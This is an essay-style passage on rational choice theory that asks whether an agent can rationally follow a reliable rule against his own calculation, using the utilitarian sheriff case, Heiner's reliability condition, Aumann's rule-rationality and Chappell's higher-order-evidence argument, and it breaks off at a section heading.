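# Local and Global Rationality: Can It Be Fully Rational to Follow a Reliable Rule Against One's Own Calculation?

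## When a calculation contradicts a reliable rule

Philosophers who study rational choice can judge a decision locally, by whether the choice looks best to the person given the facts of the case, or globally, by whether the person's way of deciding does well across all the occasions on which they would use it. The two judgments usually agree. They seem to conflict when someone has adopted a good rule and then meets a case where breaking it looks better.

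Richard Yetter Chappell's *Writing Sample: Global Rationality* (2006), an essay for his graduate school applications, describes a sheriff who is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good, with everyone's well-being counting equally. The sheriff calculates that framing an innocent person would do more good than harm. Chappell leaves the motive open, but Robert Card's version of the story, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, has a typical one: a judge could avert a riot by convicting an innocent person. The sheriff also knows that calculations like his often go wrong, and that in situations that look just like this one, a strict policy of never framing the innocent generally gives better results. What is it rational for him to do?

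Larry Alexander, a law professor, described the general difficulty at a meeting of American law teachers in 2004. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rationality of Rule-Following* (Alexander 2005), a rule may lead to fewer moral errors over the full range of cases than a bare instruction to do the right thing, yet following it in a given case may mean doing the wrong thing. If the person has no reason to follow the rule in that case, the rule amounts to the bare instruction and loses its advantage. If the person does have a reason to follow it, that is a reason not to do the right thing, which is hard to make sense of. Threats of punishment don't solve the puzzle, because they supply a self-interested reason, which is the wrong kind, and they don't deter officials who disobey in secret, as a sheriff who frames somebody presumably would.

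The puzzle also arises for non-utilitarians. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines someone who believes that torture is wrong whatever its results, except when the victim is a torturer. That person might still adopt a ban on all torture, as the surest way to get people to follow the narrower principle. Eventually a case will arise in which the potential victim is a torturer, and the ban will forbid torture that the principle allows.

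### Expected utility, rules and overrides

The sheriff's calculation is an estimate of expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing means to one's ends, is that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

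Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth −3. Its expected utility, which Hooker calls "expected value", is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If doing nothing is worth 0, the act is slightly better. The break-even point is a 37.5 per cent chance of the good outcome, so if the agent should have estimated 35 per cent instead of 40, the act's expected utility would be −0.2 and doing nothing would be better. An estimate like this, which uses the facts of the case but leaves out how reliable the estimator is, is a *local calculation*.

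A *rule* is a general instruction that settles what to do in a class of cases without a fresh weighing of each one. The legal theorist Schauer looks at how people treat a rule in cases it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. If an official lets a fifteen-year-old drive because she is careful, he is using the age limit as a rule of thumb, a rough guide he sets aside once he can see the purpose behind it. If he turns her away because she is fifteen, he is following a rule. Schauer calls the generalisation "entrenched" in the second case, meaning that it gives the official a reason to decide as it directs even when the result doesn't serve the rule's purpose. Entrenchment comes in degrees, and most real decisions fall somewhere between these two cases.

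A way of deciding is *reliable* to the extent that it picks the best available act in the cases where the agent uses it. One can ask this of rules and of calculations alike, so a rule may be the more reliable of the two and still fail now and then. (Errors also differ in size, and a proper comparison has to count that too.)

To *override* a rule is to break it because one judges that breaking it is better in the case at hand. A driver who speeds because he is late and hopes nobody is watching isn't overriding the speed limit, since he doesn't think it is mistaken here. The sheriff, by contrast, would be overriding his rule. The puzzle assumes that he can. In *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, Shapiro (2005) identifies this hidden premise as the "autonomy assumption" that people who have adopted a rule remain free not to follow it, so that each act of compliance is a new choice. Shapiro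 suggests instead that someone who adopts a rule constrains his future self. If this were literally true of the sheriff, he would have no decision left to make. But people do break rules they sincerely adopted, and most writers on the subject accept that the sheriff has a choice.

### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

Two different contrasts go by these names, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

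The sheriff's local calculation covers the suspect, the town and the likely consequences. His *all-things-considered judgement* about the same act also covers the evidence about how well people in his position calculate. Part of that evidence comes from the *global standpoint*, from which one assesses a way of deciding by how well it does across all the occasions when it is used. Chappell compares the sheriff to someone looking at two lines that look unequal because of an illusion. Once she learns how the illusion works, the lines still look unequal, but she stops believing that one is longer.

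The other contrast is between a person at a moment and the same person over a stretch of time. Chappell uses sleep as one example. Nobody drifts off while thinking of each lapse of attention as a means to drifting off, so a person lying in bed has to stop pursuing sleep in order to fall asleep. Chappell says that the whole person, over the whole night, pursues sleep sensibly by having the momentary self give up the pursuit. Sergio Tenenbaum gives a more everyday case in *Rational Powers in Action III*. Someone who means to bake a cake can always listen to whatever is playing for one more minute. Carrying on does not become a mistake at any particular minute, yet at some point it is too late to bake. Tenenbaum concludes that whether a person was rational over an interval does not depend only on whether they were rational at each moment within it.

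Neither the would-be sleeper nor the would-be baker has miscalculated. One more minute of listening really does almost no harm, and sleep really would be good. Reminding them of their past mistakes would not help, whereas past mistakes are the sheriff's whole difficulty. In a footnote to the 2006 essay, Chappell says that the distinction between judgements that admit only evidence about the question itself and judgements that also take in beliefs about one's own reliability is related to, but not the same as, the distinction between the momentary act and the agent extended over time. His essay is mostly about the agent extended over time, but the contrast between local calculation and all-things-considered judgement matters more for the question of whether to trust a reliable rule over one's own calculation. The agent extended over time becomes important again in cases where self-doubt does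 not help because the calculation contains no mistake, yet following it still leads to a bad result.

### What is best and what is rational

"What ought the sheriff to do?" can mean two things. In the fact-based sense, he ought to do whatever would actually turn out best. Chappell notes that if a rock is about to hit the back of your head, you have a reason to duck whether you know about the rock or not. In the evidence-based sense, the sheriff ought to do what his evidence supports. The two senses can give different answers. If someone has convincingly framed a defendant, the jury ought to acquit in the fact-based sense, but it may be rational for them to convict.

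Chappell considers the fact-based sense more fundamental, because a friend who knew the truth would tell the jurors to acquit and they would welcome the advice. That seems right about what jurors want, but it is less helpful to jurors who have no such friend. Hooker, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives expected value priority over actual value "when we are deciding how to act", which is the sheriff's situation.

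In the fact-based sense, a reliable rule can conflict with the best act, but this is not very puzzling. If framing this suspect really would do the most good, the sheriff who refuses does the wrong thing while acting from the best policy he could have had. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing". Chappell explains it by rejecting the almost trivial-sounding principle that if you ought to accept a strategy, and the strategy requires an act, then you ought to do that act. In the fact-based sense the principle is false, because the best available strategy can still require the wrong act in a particular case. In the evidence-based sense Chappell finds it plausible, and much of the dispute over rules is about whether he is right.

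How much the evidence-based sense demands depends on which probabilities the calculation uses. Hooker lists three candidates: the agent's own beliefs, the beliefs of people around the agent, and the evidence available at the time, whether or not anyone has taken it in. If only the agent's own beliefs count, a self-assured sheriff's confidence is enough to make the framing rational. If the available evidence counts, the poor record of such calculations is a reason against the framing even if he never considers it.

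### Why have rules at all?

The case for having rules is much less controversial than the case for following them on a particular occasion. Hooker reports that virtually all consequentialists, who assess acts, rules or motives by their consequences, agree that the best procedure for everyday moral decisions would consist of dispositions to comply with common-sense rules, such as those against attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. Hooker has three main reasons for preferring rules to fresh calculation, and they apply to the sheriff in quite different ways.

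**Error.** A person may not know all the available options, what each might lead to, or how good or probable those results would be. Even with this information, people make mistakes, especially in a hurry. They are also biased. Hooker's example is self-interest, which leads us to underestimate the size and probability of the harm our choices do to others. A sheriff who would avoid a great deal of trouble through a quick conviction is likely to misjudge how much it would harm the person convicted. Of the three reasons, only this one gives him grounds for thinking that his answer is false.

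Hooker describes choosing between two inexpensive bicycles that differ only slightly, for the ride to work. Every working day without a bicycle means an extra forty-five minutes on foot, so after sixty working days of research the buyer has lost forty-five hours, far more than the better bicycle could be worth. A rule such as "buy the first decent one" would have done better than a perfect calculation. This is a good reason not to start calculating, but it has little bearing on the sheriff, who has already finished. He can't recover the time by following the rule, and his result is no less likely to be true because it took a while to reach.

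Some benefits come from being a rule-follower. If everyone knew that other people would steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, everyone would devote a lot of resources to protecting themselves, and hardly anyone would cooperate over time. People who reliably keep to rules give others an assurance that case-by-case calculators cannot. Rule-followers can also benefit themselves, a point Parfit (2001) discusses in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, in an exchange with the philosopher David Gauthier. Trustworthy people are admitted to agreements that others will not make with the merely prudent. Parfit remarks that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and break one's promises whenever that was to one's advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for that, since their true intentions would sometimes show during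 the negotiations, so on balance it is better to actually be trustworthy.

Being trustworthy may well benefit a person, but the benefit can come before she has to keep her promise. She may then be correct in calculating that breaking it would be better. Gauthier held that keeping it is still rational, because it is rational to act on a disposition that is in one's interest to have. Many philosophers find this step the hardest to accept, and the possibility of miscalculation does nothing to support it. A sheriff who could be certain of secrecy would be in a similar position if his only reason for following the rule were to preserve public trust.

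There are four main views on problems like the sheriff's. Chappell thinks the conflict disappears once the sheriff accounts for his own unreliability. Twenty years later, in *The train to crazy town* (2026), Chappell still distrusts calculations that favour breaking norms. In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) holds that what we have reason to do can differ from what we have reason to have our rules require, so it may be rational to adopt a rule but not to follow it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a rule is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, rather than one more reason to weigh against them. The fourth view is based on commitment, and holds that a person who has sensibly settled on a policy need not reopen it every time it becomes inconvenient. Michael Bratman develops one version in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, about rules that people adopt in advance of temptation,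 and Edward McClennen develops another in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, which starts from Gauthier's argument.

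## How a rule can outperform case-by-case judgement

Following the sheriff's rule is a mistake whenever framing someone really would be for the best, but his own judgement is also wrong whenever he miscalculates. Which does better over many cases depends on how often each is wrong and how bad the mistakes are. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner worked out exactly when each does better.

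### Heiner's reliability condition

Heiner asked whether a person is better off having a given action available. Langlois (1986) explains the idea in *Coherence and Flexibility*. Someone who can't tell when to take an action may do better to bar herself from ever taking it. For the sheriff, the action is overriding the rule, so the question is whether he should allow himself any exceptions.

Suppose that overriding the rule is right in a share p of the cases it covers. When overriding is right, the sheriff overrides with probability r and gains g compared with keeping the rule. When overriding is wrong, he overrides with probability w and loses l.

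If he never overrides the rule, he has no such gains or losses, so his score is 0. If he makes exceptions, the chance that a given case is a real exception and that he acts on it is p × r, so his average gain per case is prg. The chance that it isn't a real exception but he overrides the rule anyway is (1 − p) × w, so his average loss is (1 − p)wl. Making exceptions pays if the gain is larger than the loss:

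prg > (1 − p)wl

Dividing both sides by pwg gives Heiner's condition:

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p

Heiner writes π for p and otherwise uses the same letters. He calls r/w the "reliability ratio". It measures how much more likely the sheriff is to override the rule when he should than when he shouldn't. Heiner calls the right-hand side the "tolerance limit", the lowest ratio at which exceptions are worth making. The limit is high when real exceptions are rare, or when a mistaken override does much more harm than a justified one does good.

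If r and w are equal, the sheriff cannot spot exceptions, and the condition reduces to pg > (1 − p)l. When that holds, always breaking the rule beats always keeping it. So a person who cannot spot exceptions should either always keep the rule or always break it, rather than decide case by case.

*Reliability of Decision Making* (Araki 1990), a Japanese paper that restates Heiner's later work, defines the gain and the loss as the difference between taking the action and choosing from the remaining options. The sheriff's loss, l, is therefore the harm of a wrongful conviction minus any harm that would have happened if he had kept the rule, such as a small riot.

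### A worked example

Suppose that framing someone really is for the best in 2 per cent of the cases where the sheriff considers it, so p = 0.02. He is good at recognising these cases, with r = 0.9, and he seldom sees an exception where there is none, with w = 0.1. (These numbers are only for illustration. Whether real people spot exceptions this well is an empirical matter.)

In 1,000 cases there are 20 real exceptions, and the sheriff spots 18 of them. He also wrongly sees an exception in 98 of the other 980 cases. So 116 cases look like exceptions to him, but only 18 of them (about 15.5 per cent) are. When his calculation favours breaking the rule, it is wrong more than five times out of six, even though he classifies 90 per cent of cases correctly. The rule does better because it is right in 98 per cent of cases.

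If the stakes are equal, so that g = l, the tolerance limit is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The sheriff's reliability ratio is only 9, so he should keep the rule. In every 1,000 cases, making exceptions would gain him 18 units and lose him 98. Exceptions would be worth making only if w fell below about 1.8 per cent or real exceptions made up more than a tenth of the cases.

If g is ten times l, the tolerance limit drops to 4.9 and the sheriff should make exceptions. Per 1,000 cases he gains 180 and loses 98, in units of l. Most of his overrides are still mistakes, but the justified ones more than make up for them. He breaks even when g is about 5.4 times l.

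(Heiner's condition only compares making exceptions with never making them. If g were more than 441 times l, the sheriff would do better still to break the rule every time, because the two real exceptions he misses would cost more than all the mistakes he avoids. An agent should rely on case-by-case judgement only when the stakes are between these extremes.)

The same numbers can be used to decide a single case. If all he knows is that this case looks like an exception, he has a 15.5 per cent chance of gaining g and an 84.5 per cent chance of losing l. Overriding the rule therefore has positive expected utility if g is more than about 5.4 times l. This is the same threshold as before, because dividing both sides of prg > (1 − p)wl by the probability that a case looks like an exception turns the comparison of policies into a comparison of acts.

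High stakes are thus the best argument for overriding a reliable rule, but the sheriff can misjudge the stakes. In the example he knows g and l, but in real life he has to estimate them, and his bias towards a quick conviction can distort these estimates too.

### Why uncertainty makes people follow rules

Heiner aimed to explain behaviour. He argued that people's behaviour is predictable because they can't always find the best response, whereas economists usually assume it is predictable because people choose whatever is best for them. People who could always find the best response would adjust to every change in their surroundings, which would make their behaviour very hard to predict. Because people can't do this, they fall back on a limited set of actions, which leaves out some that would help in rare conditions.

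Because of the (1 − p)/p term, the tolerance limit rises as an action is right less often. At equal stakes, the limit is 49 for an action that is right one time in fifty and 999 for one that is right one time in a thousand. On Heiner's account, people also become less reliable as their surroundings become less predictable, so fewer of their possible actions are worth keeping.

Langlois illustrates this with a game. A player gets 3 for matching another player's move and 0 for failing to, but she can also choose a "generic" action that gives her 2 whatever the other player does. If she can match more than two-thirds of the time, she should try to match. Otherwise she should always choose the generic action. Langlois points out that the player would also follow a rule if the other player always made the same move, but that rule, "always play 1", would be specialised and work only as long as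 nothing changed. "Never frame the innocent" is more like the generic action, because it is never the cleverest response to a situation but is tolerable in most.

The sheriff's evidence may mislead him, and he may misread it. Araki describes how Heiner combined these two sources of error. Suppose that the evidence points to an exception in 95 per cent of real exceptions and 5 per cent of other cases, a ratio of 19, and that the sheriff reads it with r = 0.9 and w = 0.1, a ratio of 9. Then he overrides the rule in 86 per cent of real exceptions and 14 per cent of other cases, a ratio of only 6.1. With a tolerance limit of 7, someone who read this evidence perfectly should make exceptions, but the sheriff should not. If he considered only the quality of his evidence or only his skill in reading it, he would wrongly conclude that he should make exceptions, because 19 and 9 both exceed 7.

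Gathering more information doesn't always help, because more detailed evidence is usually harder to interpret. But Heiner found that, under certain mathematical conditions, overall reliability keeps rising for a while after the information becomes complicated enough to cause mistakes, before it starts to fall. He therefore did not conclude that people should stick to what they can do without mistakes.

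Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, thinks Heiner's analysis is open to the criticism that it comes down to the effort of computation, and that more competent people would follow rules less and do better. That description is fair, and it limits what the condition can justify. A rule that is right for the sheriff might be wrong for a better-informed judge facing the same suspect, and might become wrong for the sheriff if he became more competent.

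### When the calculation gives a size as well as an answer

In Heiner's model, a case either looks like an exception or doesn't. A real calculation gives a number for the advantage of breaking the rule, and it seems natural that the sheriff should trust a large apparent advantage more than a small one. A second model allows for this by treating the apparent advantage as the true advantage plus a random error.

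Suppose that the true advantage of breaking the rule varies from case to case along a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two-thirds of cases are within one standard deviation of the mean.) Breaking the rule is then better than keeping it in only 2.3 per cent of cases. The sheriff's errors in estimating the advantage also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15, so the sheriff is as likely to underestimate the advantage as to overestimate it.

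Now suppose that his calculation shows an advantage of +20. The best estimate of the true advantage is a weighted average of this result and the mean of −10. The weight on the calculation is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true advantage, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error:

25 / (25 + 225) = 0.1

The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7. Although the sheriff's local calculation favours breaking the rule by 20, he should judge, all things considered, that breaking it is worse by 7. The chance that breaking it is better is only about 7 per cent.

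Breaking the rule would be justified only if the apparent advantage were above 90, since 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. This threshold is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of the sheriff's errors. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 15, the threshold would be 10; at 30, it would be 360.

A sheriff who trusted his calculations would break the rule whenever the result was positive, in about 26 per cent of cases. On average, he would expect to gain 9.6 each time but would actually lose 8. That is only slightly better than the loss of 10 he would make by breaking the rule at random. If his errors were also biased, he would have to correct for that first. For example, if he overstated the benefits of a convenient conviction by 10 on average, he should treat an apparent +20 as +10, which would lower the estimate of the true result from −7 to −8.

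In this model, an apparent advantage above 90 would occur about once in eight billion cases. If the sheriff ever got such a result, it would probably be because his errors don't follow the bell curve he assumed. People sometimes overlook a crucial fact, believe a liar or misplace a decimal point, and their answers are then wrong by far more than usual. If one calculation in twenty is a blunder of this kind, with errors that have a standard deviation of 100, and the rest are as before, the best estimates are quite different.

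| Apparent advantage of breaking the rule | Best estimate with ordinary errors only | Best estimate if one calculation in twenty is a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | −7 | −7.1 |
| +30 | −6 | −6.6 |
| +50 | −4 | −9.3 |
| +90 | 0 | −9.8 |

A larger apparent advantage is always a better reason to break the rule if the calculation is subject only to ordinary errors, but with occasional blunders this is true only up to about +30. Beyond that, the larger the apparent advantage, the more probable it is that it comes from a blunder, and the estimated advantage falls back towards −10. The apparent advantage would have to be in the thousands before breaking the rule became the better choice.

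This depends on blunders being more common than emergencies. Suppose instead that the sheriff makes only ordinary errors, but in one case in twenty a great deal is at stake and the true advantage has a standard deviation of 100. An apparent advantage of +90 would then almost certainly come from one of those cases, and the best estimate of the true advantage would be about +88. So a sheriff who sees an enormous benefit in framing someone has to ask whether people who see such benefits are usually in an emergency or usually mistaken. He is unlikely to have good data on this, any more than on p, r and w, and his judgement about it may be as unreliable as his judgement about the suspect.

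### Aumann's rule-rationality

The game theorist Robert Aumann has a more general theory about why people follow rules. *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995) already contrasted "rule rationality" with "act rationality", and *Rule Rationality* (2017) defines the terms. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person chooses, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole but not necessarily every time. Aumann thinks that people are mostly rule-rational. They adopt the rules that give them the highest average utility over situations that seem similar, usually without being aware of it, and follow them even when another act would be better.

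The main example in Aumann's *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* (2008) is the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and his colleagues ran as an experiment around 1981. Two people in separate rooms had to divide 100 German marks. One proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, neither got anything. They didn't know each other and would play only once. An act-rational responder would take any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer very little. But Aumann reports that most proposers offered 35 marks or more. Some offered 20, and some responders turned that down.

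In Aumann's explanation, responders follow the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, someone who accepts a bad deal gets a reputation as a pushover, and others then offer him more bad deals. Evolution has given people pride and a desire for revenge, which lead them to reject such deals without thinking about their reputation. In the experiment no one would have found out who had accepted 20 marks, but the responders still felt insulted.

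Aumann compares them to bees in an experiment by the entomologist Andreas Bertsch. While the bees were young, Bertsch put nectar only in blue artificial flowers. He then moved it to yellow ones. The bees kept going to the blue flowers until they starved. Aumann says that bees have a short period early in life when they learn which flowers have nectar, and that this serves them well in nature, where flowers of a given colour don't suddenly stop producing it.

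Aumann calls rule-rationality a "positive" notion, meaning that it describes how people behave without recommending that they follow rules. When an audience member asked about its normative implications, he answered that it had none and that he would tell the student to take the 20 marks, though he admitted that he might not do so himself. He made an exception for cases where working out the best act is more trouble than it is worth. For example, he fastens his seat belt to drive around the block at 10 kilometres an hour, because he could make the trip three times while deciding whether it was long enough to need one. His position has changed little since. Aumann's *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) and the abstract of his lecture *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (2025) both explain the failures of rules by saying that evolution works on common situations, not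 contrived ones.

Heiner's condition also favours taking the money. The students knew that the game was anonymous and that they would play it only once, so they were very unlikely to mistake an ordinary insult for a harmless one. With w close to zero, the reliability ratio is very large, and making an exception is worthwhile even if such situations are very rare. The sheriff, by contrast, can't reliably tell which cases are the exceptions.

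In the 2008 lecture, Aumann treats ethics differently from self-interest. He recalls Raskolnikov, the student in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who murders a moneylender because he thinks society would be better off without her and he could make better use of her money. Aumann thinks Raskolnikov should have asked whether a rule against murder benefits society, not whether this murder would. But the example doesn't show that ethics needs a separate standard, because Raskolnikov wanted the money and so had good reason to distrust his own calculation anyway.

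### Which cases count as similar

A rule's average result depends on which cases go into the average. Rejecting insulting offers does well across all the low offers people meet in life, but badly across offers in anonymous experiments. Langlois quotes the economist Viktor Vanberg, who describes any such grouping of cases as a "conjecture" about which situations are alike in the ways that matter for action.

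In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) build a model in which each player chooses how to sort games into groups and must then act the same way in every game in a group. If everyone puts each game in its own group, the result is act-rationality. Finer groups are always better for a person who acts alone and makes no mistakes. Heller and Winter cite a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell that more information is always better for a single decision-maker.

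With two players, a rule can do better than case-by-case judgement. In one of Heller and Winter's examples, chance picks one of two games with equal probability. In both games the players get 9 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 9.5 in the first game and 8.5 in the second, and the cooperator gets 0. Act-rational players always defect in the first game, so even if they cooperate in the second they average only 5. If both treat the two games as the same, they can cooperate in both and get 9. Neither gains by defecting in both, since 9.5 and 8.5 also average 9. If one of them starts to distinguish the games, the other sees this and defects, and the first player's payoff falls to 1.

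The players here can tell the games apart. Ignoring the difference helps them only because each can see that the other is ignoring it. Heller and Winter note that if neither could observe the other's grouping, only act-rational results would remain. A sheriff who frames people in secret can't benefit in this way, so his reason for grouping cases has to be that he makes mistakes.

How the sheriff groups cases still matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example involve an immediate threat to many lives, and that these include 15 of the 20 real exceptions. In this group p is 0.15, and the tolerance limit at equal stakes is about 5.7, below his reliability ratio of 9. In the other 900 cases the limit is 179, well above that ratio. He would do best to use his judgement when there is an immediate threat to many lives and follow the rule otherwise. This would gain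 him 5 units per 1,000 cases, whereas always following the rule would gain nothing and always using his judgement would lose 80.

Most sensible rules have exceptions like this, and the example shows why a sheriff might want one. But he also has to be able to recognise an immediate threat. If he wrongly treated more than about fifty of the other 900 cases as immediate threats, he would have done better with the complete ban.

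## The view that the conflict disappears once self-doubt is counted

A sheriff who feels torn between his calculation and his rule may simply not have finished calculating. The facts about the suspect, the town and the likely riot are *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether framing someone would do more good than harm. What he knows about the poor record of such calculations is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how well he has reasoned, or can reason, about that question. Chappell argues in *Writing Sample* that the sheriff should count both, and that the conflict then goes away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

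1. The sheriff adopted the rule because calculations in favour of framing someone are usually mistaken.
2. He has just made a calculation of this kind, and he can't see anything that sets it apart from the mistaken ones.
3. So their poor record is evidence against this calculation too.
4. What it is rational for him to do depends on the act's expected utility given all his evidence, including the higher-order evidence.
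5. When he counts all of it, the estimate favours keeping the rule.
6. So keeping the rule maximises expected utility for this very act.

If this is right, the sheriff can keep his rule and still maximise expected utility. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and equal stakes, a sheriff who trusts his calculation expects to gain one unit by overriding the rule, but once he takes his record into account, he should expect to lose about 0.69. This is why Chappell thinks that, in the evidence-based sense of "ought", someone who ought to accept a strategy also ought to do what it requires.

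Step 5 depends on the stakes. When they are high enough, the full estimate favours breaking the rule, but by the earlier arithmetic a policy of making exceptions is then better too. So the argument supports agreement between the best act and the best policy, as long as the sheriff judges both on the same group of cases. It favours following the rule only if the rule was already the best policy.

### Metacoherence

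Chappell gets from "calculations like this are usually wrong" to "I should give this one up" with the principle of *metacoherence*, which he credits to the philosopher Michael Huemer. In Chappell's version, it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that it is unjustified or probably false. A sheriff who still believes that framing the suspect would be best, while thinking that this belief is probably mistaken, violates the principle.

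The principle is related to G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", which could be true but nobody could sensibly assert. Huemer (2011), in *The puzzle of metacoherence*, takes the puzzle to support a stronger principle, that anyone who flatly believes something has to accept that they know it. The sheriff can hardly accept that he knows framing would be best if he thinks it probably wouldn't be.

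Metacoherence alone doesn't favour the rule, though. It forbids holding two beliefs together but doesn't settle which one to give up, so the sheriff could also become coherent by deciding that he is an unusually good judge of these matters. His record is evidence against that, and no principle of coherence can supply such evidence.

Metacoherence also concerns outright belief, whereas expected utility depends on probabilities. Most people who insure their house against fire will never have a fire, and would do better without the insurance. They know this is likely, but buying it is still sensible. Similarly, the sheriff might have to give up the belief that framing the suspect would turn out best, yet framing him might have the higher expected utility because of a small chance of preventing a massacre. To rule this out, he needs an estimate of the stakes as well as a low opinion of his own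 judgement.

The principle also doesn't settle how far he should lower his estimate. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, finds it highly plausible that evidence of a mistake in people's reasoning should make them less confident in it, but notes that attempts to say exactly how have run into problems. Some philosophers reject step 4 altogether when the original reasoning was correct.

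### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The idea that utilitarians should usually not decide by calculating utility is much older than Chappell's essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should determine the rules but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". The classical utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick also rejected calculation as the general way to make moral decisions.

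Chappell takes the idea mainly from R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels. At the *intuitive* level, people act on principles they have absorbed, such as honesty, and often reject an act simply because they notice it would be dishonest. At the *critical* level, they use utility to decide which principles to absorb. Honesty passes this test because honest people do more good than people who lie whenever it seems useful.

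Hare illustrated the two levels with two imaginary characters. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can do all his moral thinking at the critical level. The "prole" has those weaknesses to an extreme degree and has to rely on intuition. Real people have characteristics of both, to different extents and at different times.

Hare's distinction helps the sheriff see why he has the rule, but the hard case is one where he has already begun thinking critically and concluded that he should break it. An archangel who reached that conclusion would be right to frame the suspect. Chappell adds that a human being who reaches it should notice that he isn't an archangel. If he takes this into account too, his critical thinking should lead him back to the answer his intuitions gave him.

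### Naive and prudent utilitarians

Chappell restated the argument in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, a November 2022 post. A *naive* utilitarian breaks a rule whenever a crude calculation of the most obvious consequences gives a positive number. A *prudent* utilitarian has the same goal but takes into account that such calculations are unreliable.

Chappell compares agents to archers on a windy day. The naive archer aims straight at the target and misses because the wind blows the arrow off course. A more sophisticated archer aims to one side, which may look like a mistake but makes a hit more likely. A master archer adjusts without thinking, and it seems obvious to her where to aim. None of them would do better by giving up on hitting the target. Chappell admits that an evil demon could arrange things so that only people who were trying to miss would hit it, but considers this much weirder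 than the ordinary situation.

The comparison works well for bias, since the sheriff's wish for a quick conviction pushes his estimates in one direction, as the wind pushes the arrows. It works less well for random errors. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has no reason to change her aim, but the sheriff needs to correct for random errors too, because he will be tempted to break the rule only when his calculation is unusually favourable, and such results often come from mistakes. He also has more trouble learning the right correction, because he rarely finds out what would have happened if he had let the suspect go, whereas the archer sees where her arrows land.

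Chappell lists six reasons, from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, why utilitarians shouldn't calculate case by case. Not all of them cast doubt on a calculation that someone has already made.

| Mackie's reason | What it means for a sheriff who has already calculated |
|---|---|
| People usually lack the time and energy | He has spent them already, though haste may have led to mistakes |
| The relevant information is often unavailable | His answer is less likely to be true |
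| People's interests and affections distort their judgement | His answer is less likely to be true, and probably leans towards what suits him |
| Weakness of will may stop people from doing what they have found to be right | This has no bearing on whether his answer is true |
| Other people may misuse a justified exception as a precedent | This is a cost he should have included, and it is smaller if he can keep the act secret |
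| A workable morality can't be too demanding | This has no bearing on whether his answer is true |

Only missing information, bias and haste give the sheriff higher-order evidence against his answer. Chappell concludes that, all things considered, violating people's rights has an "extremely negative" expected value, but self-doubt alone can't establish this. Doubting a calculation pulls the estimate back towards the usual value of acts of that kind. That value was −10 in the earlier bell-curve example, and no amount of self-doubt could push the estimate below it. If framing people has an extremely negative expected value, that must be because framing people usually does a great deal of harm.

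Some of this harm is the loss of trust that Hooker describes. Chappell quotes Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, who add that a reputation for breaking norms would make it harder for utilitarians to do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in a society where everyone decided by calculating the overall good, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. Any damage to trust or reputation is an ordinary consequence of the act, so a careful local calculation would already include it.

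### Why this isn't rule utilitarianism

Chappell's prudent utilitarian would usually behave like a *rule utilitarian*, who thinks that an act is right if it complies with the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. But the prudent utilitarian cares about the results of each act and uses rules to find the act with the best results. If both somehow became certain that breaking a good rule would do more good this time, the prudent utilitarian would break it, and the rule utilitarian might not.

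Chappell also distinguishes the prudent utilitarian from two other characters. Peter Railton's "sophisticated" utilitarian accepts the theory but has whatever motives and habits of thought she expects to be for the best, even if they aren't utilitarian ones. A "self-effacing" utilitarian has given up believing in the theory because giving it up would be for the best. The prudent utilitarian still believes the theory and still tries to do good. Chappell's argument therefore applies to a sheriff who can think openly about why he has his rule.

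Chappell's *Deontic Fictionalism* (2023) applies the same distinction to people who say that utilitarians need more *deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. These people may only want utilitarians to respect certain constraints in practice, which a utilitarian can accept. Or they may mean that something other than good results justifies the constraints. Evidence that people calculate badly supports the practical claim but not the theoretical one.

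The terminology is not entirely settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "partial rule-consequentialism" for judging acts by their consequences but making decisions by rules, so by its definitions most act-consequentialists are partial rule-consequentialists. This is only a difference in labels, since Chappell's prudent utilitarian clearly doesn't accept full rule-consequentialism, on which the rules also determine which acts are wrong.

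### Remembering one's record at the right moment

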